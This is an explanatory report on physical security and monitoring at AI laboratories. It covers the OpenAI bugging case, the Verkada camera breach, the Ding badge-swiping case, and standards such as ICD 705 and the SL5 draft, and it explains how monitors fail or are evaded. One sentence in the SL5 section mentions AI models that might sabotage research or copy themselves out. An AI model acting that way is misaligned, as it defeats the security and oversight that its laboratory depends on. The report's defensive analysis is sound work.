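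The footage of the employee walking near the room is weak evidence because he worked there, and it became relevant only once investigators knew that a recorder had been behind the television. The footage from 5 October is stronger evidence because it suggests that he knew where to look, but it does not show who planted the recorder a week earlier. A photograph caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October footage as showing him planting the device, but the complaint describes him returning to a room where staff had already found one.

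#### The dispute since October

Prosecutors added in a filing on 23 November that the dozens of September recordings from OpenAI were among hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. Some had AI-generated transcripts, and he appeared to have sorted the files by date and uploaded at least some to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and that at least one captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

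If prosecutors have correctly dated the recorder behind the television, it was there for at most 72 hours before staff found it, so most of the 160 hours must have come from another recorder or an earlier installation that nobody noticed. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's monitoring missed the eavesdropping for weeks rather than two days.

Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overcurious tinkerer with no worse intentions. In a motion, they said the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the lawyers were wrong to assume the investigation was complete.

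The courts have so far dealt mainly with whether Alfozan might flee. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release him despite an offer of his assets and Saudi consular backing for a bond, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). In November, District Judge Vince Chhabria questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

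Tse reversed course on 24 November and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and the request was due for a hearing on 3 December. None of these rulings decides whether he is guilty, which is a matter for the trial.

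#### Investigating an act and interrupting it

The office cameras helped OpenAI investigate, but there is no sign that they interrupted anything. Someone can plug a device into a USB port in seconds, so even a guard watching live video of the room would probably have arrived too late to prevent it. A camera in the room on 28 September might still have shown who did it.

A listening device, however, does harm only after it is installed, so the defender has more time to respond than when someone steals a drive. If the recorder only stored sound, whoever planted it gained nothing until he came back for it or its memory card, and the defender had until then to find it. The alleged questions about remote access suggest someone had considered a device that could also transmit. The defender would have had to find such a device before the first confidential meeting. Sweeping the room before each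 such meeting could find it in time, but sweeping every few weeks might not.

Video for an investigation has to cover the right place, carry the correct time and be kept until somebody needs it. Stopping an act in progress requires a live alarm, an operator who believes it and guards near enough to intervene. One camera can serve both purposes, but a laboratory with hundreds of cameras and nobody ready to respond can only use them to investigate afterwards. Counting cameras does not show whether anyone will respond, so an assessor can test this by sending a colleague into a restricted room and timing how long it takes for someone to appear.

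### The guards

The response usually depends on people who do not work for the laboratory. In August 2026 Allied Universal, which supplies Anthropic's guards, warned the company that the guards might strike. *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Anthropic told staff at its San Francisco offices to work from home on 24 and 25 August.

The guards' union, part of the Service Employees International Union, said it knew nothing of a strike. It had not called a vote to authorise one, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*, and there was no evidence of a walkout on those days. However, the union had been in a dispute with Allied Universal and other security companies in California, and had been negotiating with them since about April over pay, health insurance and training. Anthropic was not a party to the talks, so it could not settle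 the dispute or judge the warning for itself.

TechRadar concluded that sending staff home would have removed almost all of the effect of a strike. This is probably right about staff safety but less convincing for security as a whole. Equipment and papers stay in the building, where fewer people are around to notice an intruder, and confidential work moves to homes that have no guards. A laboratory that wanted to keep its most valuable methods inside approved rooms would have had to stop some of its work for two days.

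In early September the union announced that roughly 14,000 security officers had authorised a strike. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reported that they guarded the California offices of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but worked for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld. The union then gave 72 hours' notice of a strike starting at 4:30 a.m. on 18 September. The day before, nobody knew how many technology offices it would affect. The strike went ahead, as KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* reported.

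The dispute also drew attention to working conditions that affect everyday security. World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*, an article in a Chinese-language newspaper, cites research by the UC Berkeley Labor Center on guards across California. Their median pay was $20.09 an hour, compared with $28.16 for all workers in the state, and annual turnover in 2024 was 91.6 percent. At that rate, many of the guards answering alarms are likely to be new to the building, and a guard who needs an extra three minutes to find the right cage lengthens a 300-second response to 480 seconds.

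Tejinder Singh, a night guard at Google's campus in Mountain View and a member of the union's bargaining committee, told the newspaper that on some nights one or two guards cover 10 to 15 buildings. He also said someone once broke in during a shift change and stole laptops. His union role gives him a reason to stress understaffing, and the figures describe Google's campus, not an AI laboratory's server hall. But if one guard is responsible for 15 buildings, the response time depends on which building she is in when the alarm sounds, and a second alarm has to wait until she has dealt with the first.

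## When nobody checks the monitoring system

Guards can respond only to alarms that reach them. A monitoring room may be quiet because nothing has happened, or because the equipment or the people responsible for it have failed. An operator often cannot tell which from the screen.

### Five kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is an event that a monitoring system should alert someone to but doesn't. Blind spots have five common causes, and each needs its own check.

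The simplest gap is a place that no sensor covers. Perhaps nobody thought the room needed a camera, or its use has changed since the installers left. The OpenAI conference room where staff found a hidden recorder had no camera at the time. Testing the existing sensors won't reveal a missing one, because they may all pass. An assessor has to walk through the site with a list of what the laboratory needs to protect, and check what would detect an intruder at every room, door and window.

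Silent faults are another cause, such as a stuck door sensor, a camera whose picture has frozen, or a recorder that has stopped saving video because its disk is full. The faulty device is still on the equipment list, so checking the list won't reveal the fault. The assessor has to open the door or walk past the camera, check whether the operator notices, and look for the recording the next day.

A record can also be false from the start, even though every device works. A badge reader correctly registers a card at 9:02, and the log shows the card owner's name, but the owner may be somewhere else. Testing the reader would not reveal the error. Someone has to compare the log with a different type of record, such as video of the entrance or the location from which the owner's laptop connected to the network.

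An outsider or a supplier may also be able to reach the monitoring system itself. Companies that sell cameras, badge databases and alarm panels often keep logins so they can fix them. An intruder who gets the same access can watch the site and may be able to change the system's settings or records. The assessor should list every account that can reach the system, including suppliers' accounts, ask for evidence of how people have used them, and include the system in penetration tests.

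Finally, an alarm can arrive but lead to no action. The operator may dismiss it, a manager may accept the explanation of the employee who caused it, or that employee may have permission to delete it. An assessor can trace a sample of past alarms to their final decisions, noting who made each decision, on what evidence, and who could have altered the record. The sample should include alarms that testers set off deliberately, because if one of those is missing from the log, somebody has lost or removed it.

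### How many sensors are dead

A laboratory can estimate how many of its sensors have silent faults. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a sensor fails silently once every 730 days on average, and a technician tests it every 90 days. A fault can begin at any point between two tests, so it lasts 45 days on average before the technician finds it. The sensor is therefore dead for about (1/730) x 90/2 = 0.062 of the time, or 6 percent. At a site with 400 sensors, about 25 are dead at any moment. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because a dead sensor cannot fail again before its repair.)

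If the technician tests and repairs all 400 sensors on one day, none are dead that evening, but about 46 are dead by the next test. Spreading the tests over the 90 days keeps the number dead near 25 throughout. If nobody tested the sensors, about 253 would be dead after two years.

Many alarm systems can also test themselves, for example by sending a signal to each sensor and waiting for a reply.

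| Testing | Share of time a sensor is silently dead | Dead sensors out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every 90 days | 6.2% | 25 |
| Full test every 30 days | 2.1% | 8 |
| Daily self-test that finds every fault | 0.07% | 0.3 |
| Daily self-test that finds 90% of faults, plus a full test every 90 days | 0.7% | 2.7 |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because a self-test usually checks the electronics and not whether the sensor can still do its job. A camera knocked towards a wall, for example, still sends a picture. In that row, the self-test misses a tenth of faults, and these account for about nine-tenths of the silent dead time. A laboratory comparing products should therefore ask both how often a self-test runs and which faults it can find.

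A self-test finds faults but doesn't repair them. If repairs take ten days, another five or six sensors will be out of service at any moment. But the operator knows which ones, and can post a guard beside an important door until the technician arrives.

A yearly average understates how much a dead sensor weakens detection on the days it is dead. In the earlier example of an intruder stealing a drive, with guards who took 480 seconds to respond, the chance of detecting the intruder in time was 0.90 with a working door sensor and 0.50 with a dead one. If that sensor is dead 6 percent of the time and the others always work, the average is about 0.88, only slightly below 0.90. But the chance is 0.50 on about 22 days a year, and someone inside who has noticed the fault knows which days those are.

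Like the earlier example, this leaves out shared faults, such as a bad software update that silences dozens of sensors at once.

### The Verkada breach

Frequent testing does little to fix a monitoring system that outsiders can get into. Verkada, a Californian company, sells security cameras that customers watch and manage through its web platform, Command. It sold more than 240,000 of them between 2019 and 2021. The fullest official account of its security failures is the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). The department filed it after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Because it is a complaint, it contains allegations rather than court findings.

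In December 2020 an intruder entered a server that Verkada used to build firmware, the software that runs inside devices such as cameras, after an employee failed to restore the server's security settings. Verkada learned of this more than two weeks later from Amazon Web Services, its cloud provider. A firm that investigated could not establish whether the intruder had taken any data, because Verkada had not kept adequate logs. The firm recommended better detection and alerts, among other fixes. In February 2021 another firm reported serious gaps in Verkada's account monitoring, administrator privileges and logging.

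Verkada had not closed these gaps when a different intruder got in on 8 March 2021, through a weakness in its customer-support server. He took over a support account with the highest level of privileges. Verkada's staff used Command to help customers with their cameras, so the account gave him access to the customers' live video. Customers with strong passwords and secure networks could not have kept him out. He explored for hours and then told the news media. Verkada found out when a media outlet asked it for comment.

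The intruder could have watched more than 150,000 live cameras, and Verkada's own investigation found that he accessed thousands, some for more than 90 minutes. The company says it has no evidence that he accessed more than a subset of the cameras belonging to 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. But Verkada lacked centralised logging, so the absence of such evidence is less reassuring than it would be if its records were complete.

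He also took recorded video, floor plans, Wi-Fi credentials, users' permissions and data from audit logs, and ran commands on customers' cameras. At an AI laboratory, the same access could reveal whiteboards, screens and the places that no camera covers. Running commands is a separate danger because it gives an outsider control of a computer inside the building. Checking only the picture would not have revealed this, because the camera still worked.

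The US Department of Justice said in its complaint that Verkada's customers had no independent way to learn of the company's failures. The cameras' security was an inherited control, and customers relied largely on Verkada's own assurances about it. Even after Verkada had tried to fix the problems, an outside assessor found in July 2021 that attackers could retrieve video belonging to other organisations.

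Under a proposed settlement, Verkada had to set up a comprehensive security programme and pay $2.95 million, according to Hunton's *FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with Security Camera Firm*. The case also covered marketing emails and misleading reviews, so the sum does not measure the harm from the breach.

### The badge record in the Ding case

Google had a system that should have been able to detect a false badge record. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google kept badge times and locations in the same database as the internet addresses employees logged in from. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use in another, the database would produce an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google also had guards across the campus and cameras on most building entrances.

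On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, a colleague scanned the badge of Google engineer Linwei Ding while he was in China promoting his own start-up. Ding worked on software for Google's AI supercomputers. The colleague was his intern, according to The Wire China's account of the trial, and Google failed to flag the mismatch between Ding's badge and his laptop. The indictment does not say whether the mismatch triggered an alert. Google's system may not have compared the two, or it may have produced an alert that nobody acted on.

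Google did notice that Ding had uploaded files from its network to a personal account on 2 December. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. the next day in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. The intern scanned Ding's badge at the office on 8 December as well.

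Ding told Fuller he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted Google's information from his devices and accounts. An alarm had reached Fuller, a human investigator, within a week, but he closed the case on Ding's word. Google had not yet discovered that Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 other confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023.

Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Investigators then reviewed video of the entrance and saw another person scanning his badge. The earliest of that footage was already 25 days old. It contradicted the badge log, but nobody had compared the two.

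Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip, The Wire China reports. The suspension apparently did not cover physical access, because he entered the campus the next morning with a guest badge. He tried repeatedly to log in and failed, but he still deleted thousands of files from his laptop before Google locked it. Google's activity logs recorded the deletions, so evidence that the files had existed survived.

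The intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for their colleagues after Google required them to return to the office in 2023. Any laboratory that uses badges to check attendance gives otherwise honest employees a reason to create false records, which makes the log less reliable as evidence of who was in the building. If the practice was widespread at Google, it could also have caused many harmless location mismatches. Google's staff already had a lot to sort through, because the software that tracks uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day.

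#### The outcome of the trial

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge upheld the trade secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions for insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

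On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

Prosecutors presented the badge scans as one of the ways he hid what he had done, not as a separate charge. The scans came months after he had taken the trade secrets. An accurate door log might have exposed his absence in December, but it would not have stopped the copying.

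### The regress argument

An obvious remedy in both cases is for somebody to check the monitoring system. But whoever does so may also fail, a problem familiar from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Overseeing a site requires monitors, whether people or devices, that the overseer can trust.
2. Any monitor can fail, or somebody can corrupt it, without its reports revealing the problem.
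3. The overseer can therefore trust a monitor only if another monitor checks it.
4. The second monitor can fail in the same way, so it needs a third, and so on.
5. Either the chain of monitors never ends, or it ends with one that nobody checks, and trust in all the others depends on that one.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Verkada twice learned about an intruder from outsiders, and Google's badge log contained false entries that looked like true ones. The third premise is weaker because it assumes that trust is all or nothing, but a laboratory can reasonably rely on a monitor with a small, known chance of failure. It also assumes that checks must form a chain, with each monitor checking the one before it.

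A laboratory can check two records against each other without putting one system in charge of the other. If the badge log shows Ding entering the building and the camera shows someone else, at least one record is misleading, and an investigator can find out which. Somebody still has to compare them, and that person may be careless or dishonest. This doesn't fully solve the problem of who checks the checker, but a laboratory can reduce the risk at each step without hiring an endless series of overseers.

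### Ways to check without another overseer

Suppose that a badge log, an entrance camera and a laptop's location each miss a false presence one time in ten. If the failures are independent and somebody compares all three records, a false presence goes undetected only once in a thousand cases. The records also need to be of different kinds, because a second badge reader would have registered Ding's card just as the first did.

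Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both do something wrong and hide it. For example, the employee who issues badges should not be able to edit the entry log, and the subject of an alarm should not supply the only evidence for closing it. Under this rule, Fuller would have needed evidence besides Ding's statement, such as the entrance video, to close the case.

Unannounced tests deal with the regress more directly. A tester who opens a restricted door at 3:10 knows what happened, so she can check the log without relying on a higher authority. A few tests can also reveal a badly run process. If operators wrongly dismiss half of all genuine alarms, they have only about a 3 percent chance of passing five independent tests. Rarer failures take more tests to find. A process that fails one time in ten still has about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 such tests in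 a row.

Tamper-evident logs make later changes detectable. In a common design, the computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the laboratory regularly gives the latest hash to a person who has no access to the log. If the recalculated hash doesn't match that copy, somebody has altered the history. Entries made since the last copy could still be changed without detection, which is a reason to send a copy every hour instead of every month.

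A tamper-evident log protects an entry only after the computer has written it. Ding's badge entries were false when they were written, so such a log would not have exposed them. Detecting them required a different record, and a tamper-evident log might be needed to detect changes to that record.

### Where independence breaks down

The one-in-a-thousand figure depends on the three records failing independently. If a single cause has a 5 percent chance of making all three fail, a false presence goes undetected about 51 times in a thousand. Adding a fourth record with the same weakness would reduce that only to about 50. The laboratory would do better to find and remove the common cause.

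One such cause is a shared supplier. Verkada sold building access control as well as cameras, so a customer's badge records and video could have seemed independent while both relied on one company's security. The complaint's account of the breach does not allege that the intruder altered door records, but an assessor should still ask whether a single supplier account could give access to both the badge records and the video. Buying from two companies may not make the records independent if both companies store their data with the same cloud provider or use the same component.

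Shared administrators create a similar problem inside the laboratory. One engineer may manage the badge database, the video archive and the server that sets the time on both. The three systems then provide no more protection against that engineer than one would. An assessor can find shared administrators by listing everyone who can change or delete each record and looking for names that appear more than once. The list should include people who can reset another administrator's password.

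Collusion defeats separation of duties, even when the people involved don't share a plan. The intern testified that Ding did not tell her he was going to China to raise money for a start-up. She may have thought she was helping her boss get around an attendance rule. A laboratory that calculates how likely two employees are to conspire in a theft could therefore underestimate how easily one of them could get help. Rotating duties does little to prevent a single favour, but the entrance camera was useful in this case because it recorded the favour.

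Tests are also not independent if the company that supplies the guards runs them. Its managers have a reason to warn the guards beforehand, so a perfect result may show only that the guards were warned. Someone outside the company should choose the time of each test and keep it secret.

The hardest case is a senior manager who controls the records, the administrators and the choice of tester. An arrangement overseen only by that manager can provide little protection against him. Someone outside his control must hold a copy of the evidence that he cannot change. Nuclear inspectors authenticate images from cameras at sites run by others for a similar reason. The outsider must also be able to check that the evidence was true when the laboratory recorded it, which may mean visiting the site and opening a door herself.

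## Written standards for sites that hold model weights

An outside inspector needs a standard to compare a site with. Four are widely used: SOC 2, a set of criteria from American accountants; ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls; and ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for classified intelligence. None of the four mentions model weights, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts SP 800-53 and ICD 705 for AI laboratories.

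| Standard | Issuing body | Attacker in mind | Requirements for the building | Monitoring | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | None named | Only authorised people can get in | Detection of breached barriers, as a suggestion | An accounting firm's report |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Whoever the company's own risk assessment identifies | Perimeters, entry controls, secure rooms | Continuous monitoring of the premises | A certificate from a certification body |
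| SP 800-53 | NIST, a US government agency | None named; baselines depend on possible harm | Up to 22 controls, which the organisation tailors | Monitoring of entry and review of logs; alarms and cameras from the moderate baseline up | No certificate; assessment under a separate programme |
| ICD 705 | US Director of National Intelligence | Foreign intelligence services | Exact specifications for walls, doors, ducts, sound and emissions | Sensors at entrances and inside, with response times | Accreditation by a government official |
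| SL5 draft | SL5 Task Force | The most capable states | A subset of ICD 705, plus vestibules and escorts | ICD 705's sensors; the rest comes from other baselines | Accreditation by the company's own security chief or site manager |

### What a building must have

SOC 2 has the loosest requirements. Criterion CC6.4 of the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2017) requires a company to restrict physical access to authorised people. It suggests withdrawing access from people who leave and reviewing the list of those who remain, but companies may choose other methods. The criteria do not specify the strength of walls or the number of doors. The auditor tests the controls that each company describes, so a laboratory with one locked door and another with guarded vestibules could both receive a clean report.

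ISO/IEC 27001 is broader. In the 2022 edition, 14 of the 93 controls in Annex A are physical, including controls on perimeters, entry, clear desks, cabling, and equipment maintenance and disposal. Most are a sentence long. A company can leave out a control if it explains why in its statement of applicability, so anyone relying on the certificate should also read that statement.

The PE family in SP 800-53 covers physical and environmental protection. NIST sorts these controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a breach would do. It leaves some details for each organisation to set, such as how often to review the list of people who may enter. According to NIST, the latest release, 5.2.0, focuses on software updates and patches, so most of the physical controls still date from 2020.

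ICD 705 is far more exact. Its accompanying technical specifications require fixed bars or a grille on any duct through the perimeter with a cross-section over 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres), so that nobody can crawl through. An office has few ducts that large, but a server hall cooled with outside air needs much more duct area. If the air warms by 12 degrees as it passes through, a one-megawatt hall needs about 69 cubic metres of it a second. At five metres a second, that takes nearly 14 square metres of duct, more than 200 times the threshold. Water carries heat much better, so a water-cooled hall is much easier to seal. With a ten-degree rise and a flow of two metres a second, a pair of pipes about 12 centimetres across could cool the same hall. Thiergart and colleagues expect that AI data centres may need an updated ICD 705 with additions specific to them.

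### Sensors and cameras

The AICPA says little about monitoring buildings. Under criterion CC7.2, it suggests that a company's detection measures should be able to pick up a breached physical barrier.

ISO/IEC 27001 is firmer. Control 7.4, which ISO added in 2022, reads: "Premises shall be continuously monitored for unauthorized physical access." A companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, recommends cameras and detectors, regular tests, tamper-proof panels, and protection against outsiders watching the video or switching the system off remotely. This advice addresses both the stuck door sensor and a breach like Verkada's, but it is only advice, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not show that the company followed it.

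In SP 800-53 the relevant control is PE-6. An organisation must monitor entry to the facility, review the access logs at intervals that it chooses, and coordinate the results with the people who handle security incidents. NIST also offers four enhancements:

| Enhancement | What it adds | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| PE-6(1) | Intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment, such as cameras | Moderate and high |
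| PE-6(2) | Automated recognition of intrusions and automated responses | None |
| PE-6(3) | Video of chosen areas, with set times for reviewing and keeping recordings | None |
| PE-6(4) | Extra monitoring of the rooms that contain the computers | High |

An organisation on the high baseline therefore needs surveillance equipment, but no baseline includes the enhancement that would require it to decide how long to keep the video. Retention mattered at Google, where investigators found that Linwei Ding's badge records were false by looking at footage up to 25 days old. If Google had deleted recordings after two weeks, the badge log might have gone unchallenged.

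ICD 705 relies mainly on alarm sensors, with contacts or similar devices on the entrances and motion detectors inside. Its technical specifications treat cameras as a supplement for watching the entrance, which is reasonable because a camera inside a classified room could record the secrets the room protects. But motion detectors are useful only when a room is supposed to be empty. They cannot show what a technician is doing in a staffed server hall, and ICD 705 relies on clearances and supervision for that.

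### Which attackers the standards anticipate

The AICPA and ISO let each company identify its own risks. A laboratory that considers laptop theft its main risk can build its security programme around that, and its certificate may look the same as that of a laboratory preparing for attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

NIST did not design its baselines around a particular attacker either. In the 2013 edition of SP 800-53, it said that the baselines did not address insiders or advanced persistent threats (capable attackers who stay inside an organisation's systems for a long time). RAND's levels from SL3 upwards are meant to address these attackers. An organisation can add stricter controls from NIST's catalogue, but it has to know that it needs them.

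The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and other common standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models and has one owner and one user. It finds that many existing controls still apply, but that the standards were not written for AI training. Most of the gaps are digital. On the physical side, it finds that data-centre standards outside classified work rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic emissions. Laboratories must either treat a training site like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, which makes sites hard to compare. As a stopgap, the report recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and adding to it.

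### How an organisation shows compliance

An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and any failures, so a customer can learn more from it than from a certificate. If the laboratory rents its server hall, the report may leave out the hall operator's controls and simply list the ones the laboratory expects the operator to have. The customer then needs the operator's report as well.

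An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lasts three years, during which the certification body makes surveillance visits, normally once a year. NIST issues no certificates for SP 800-53. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, uses its catalogue of controls and requires an independent assessment. But a private laboratory that claims to follow SP 800-53 may have had no outside assessment.

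Under ICD 705, a government official reviews the plans for a room before construction begins and later accredits the room. Other agencies can usually rely on that accreditation. A laboratory cannot apply for accreditation on its own, because a government agency has to sponsor the room for classified work.

The method of assessment affects whether anyone finds a sensor stuck at "closed". A SOC 2 auditor has no reason to test it unless the laboratory has listed door alarms among its controls, and even then may test only a sample. Suppose 25 of 400 sensors are dead, as in the earlier example of a site that tests them every 90 days. A random sample of 25 would include at least one dead sensor about 81 percent of the time, but fewer than two on average. The sample would probably reveal a maintenance problem, but someone would still have to find the other dead sensors.

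### Where the SL5 draft came from

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. The task force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May.

The draft credits a 100-person technical group of engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators, alongside a group of senior decision-makers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a total of about 50 participants across both groups, but may describe an earlier stage. The people the draft thanks by name include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the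 US National Security Agency. Thiergart and colleagues caution that these people do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

The technical group had five working groups, on machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security. It had none on physical security, which Thiergart and colleagues call the foundation for all the other protections. None of the 19 people thanked has a job title that indicates expertise in guarding buildings, though the list is unfinished. RAND's panel for the 2024 report had no separate category for such specialists either. People who run guard forces and alarm rooms may therefore have contributed less to both documents than the physical requirements suggest.

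The attacker in the draft is the strongest that RAND defines, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues assume these experts are years ahead of published research and can use access their state has built up over decades. Besides the weights, the draft covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, data that someone could use to sabotage a model, and outputs that someone could use to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues expect the draft to be used mainly at a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The draft also treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider, but does not yet include measures specific to them.

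The task force wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. It does not ask any laboratory to make that decision now. A laboratory cannot build and shield a windowless building in six months, so version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, new hardware and staff vetting.

### Three physical controls and no cameras

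The draft is an overlay, a document that keeps an existing set of controls and adds guidance or fills in blanks. For example, NIST's control PE-3(8) requires vestibules at locations that the organisation chooses, and Thiergart and colleagues specify every entrance and exit of a red zone. A company that already uses SP 800-53 can see what it would have to change without reading a new standard.

Only three of the draft's 43 controls belong to the PE family. They cover escorts, vestibules and protection against emissions. NIST's ordinary baselines include none of the three, which helps explain why the task force had to add them. The draft does not include PE-6, the monitoring control. A separate chapter on facilities requires ICD 705's entrance sensors and motion detectors, so a red zone would have alarms. However, neither that chapter nor the PE section mentions cameras.

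Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 also requires most controls in existing high-security baselines, and that the complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Department of Defense's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information. According to the undated *SL5 Control Catalog*, IL6 includes the high FedRAMP baseline and further rules for national security systems and classified information. FedRAMP's high baseline builds on NIST's, which includes alarms, surveillance equipment and extra monitoring of computer rooms. The baselines would therefore bring in cameras, but a laboratory that planned a building from version 0.1 alone could overlook them.

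The omission could cause problems because cameras may be hard to add to a red zone later. The draft bans wireless devices, so every camera needs a cable, and any cable that leaves through the shielded wall needs an opening that does not weaken the shielding. Video may also show screens or documents that contain protected information. Under the draft's rules, a system with network access to such information has to be inside a red zone, so the room where guards watch the video might also have to be a red zone. A laboratory needs to know this before it draws the floor plan. The next version could add guidance on cameras to PE-6, including which areas to film, who may watch the video and how long to keep the recordings.

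### A company that accredits itself

The draft replaces ICD 705's government accrediting official with the company's chief security officer or site security manager. Under the government rules, a site security manager oversees security during construction and reports any departures from the specifications to the accrediting official. At an SL5 site, the same manager could both discover a gap in the shielding and decide that it is acceptable.

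One practical reason for this choice is that US intelligence agencies accredit rooms for classified information, and a private company's model weights are not normally classified. Another is that a laboratory that wants to reach SL5 within six months cannot wait for Congress or the White House to create a new accreditation body. The security chief also knows the site better than a visiting official would.

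But the security chief works for the company that paid for the building. Refusing accreditation could leave an expensive hall unused and delay a model, while a flaw in the walls might never be discovered. The draft would let one manager accredit the building, but it is much stricter about individual employees and requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights.

In Appendix A, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Until they settle it, an SL5 accreditation gives an insurer or customer little more than the company's own word. A laboratory can bring in an outside assessor before its security chief signs, but the facilities chapter does not require one.

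Other specialists also consider outside checks a priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas for work, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh for importance. Several of the authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories. Two of them, Gekker and Omer Nevo, also appear in the SL5 draft's acknowledgements.

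A working copy of the standard, marked as updated on 4 June, is still numbered version 0.1 (SL5 Task Force, 2026). Its facilities chapter, SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, keeps the March wording on accreditation and still does not mention cameras.

### NIST starts with the computers

The US government has begun work on its own standard. In July, NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and recommends basic protections. The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems for accessing, managing and running AI workloads and storing the data. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative.

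The document is voluntary for private companies, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's security publications often end up in government contracts. If this one does before its counterpart for buildings exists, a supplier could have detailed obligations for its servers but none under the same framework for the physical security of the room that houses them.

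The physical-security industry's standards are also at an early stage. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* is the starting point for more detailed best practices from the association's data-centre advisory board. One principle is that security staff should be involved before a company buys land or signs a lease. This would be essential for SL5, because a laboratory that has already leased a hall with windows and shared walls may not be able to convert it.

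### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for centres that would only do inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. RAND believes that builders could reach SL5 in such a centre with proven technology. In 2024 it had judged SL5 impossible for the time being, but inference can be restricted much more tightly than research. An inference centre can run the same program for months, whereas researchers change their code every day and move large files between machines.

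RAND's design divides the system into strictly separated parts, some of them connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A diode that lets questions in cannot let anything out, so answers need a separate route that the builder can restrict. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the design meets its specification. The design also keeps features to a minimum, because each extra function is one more thing for an attacker to exploit and for engineers to prove correct.

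RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Limited connectivity rules out many products that need a model to search the web or work with a customer's files. Fixed software prevents the laboratory from quickly repairing a flaw or adding a feature, and restricted physical access prevents technicians from entering freely when a part fails.

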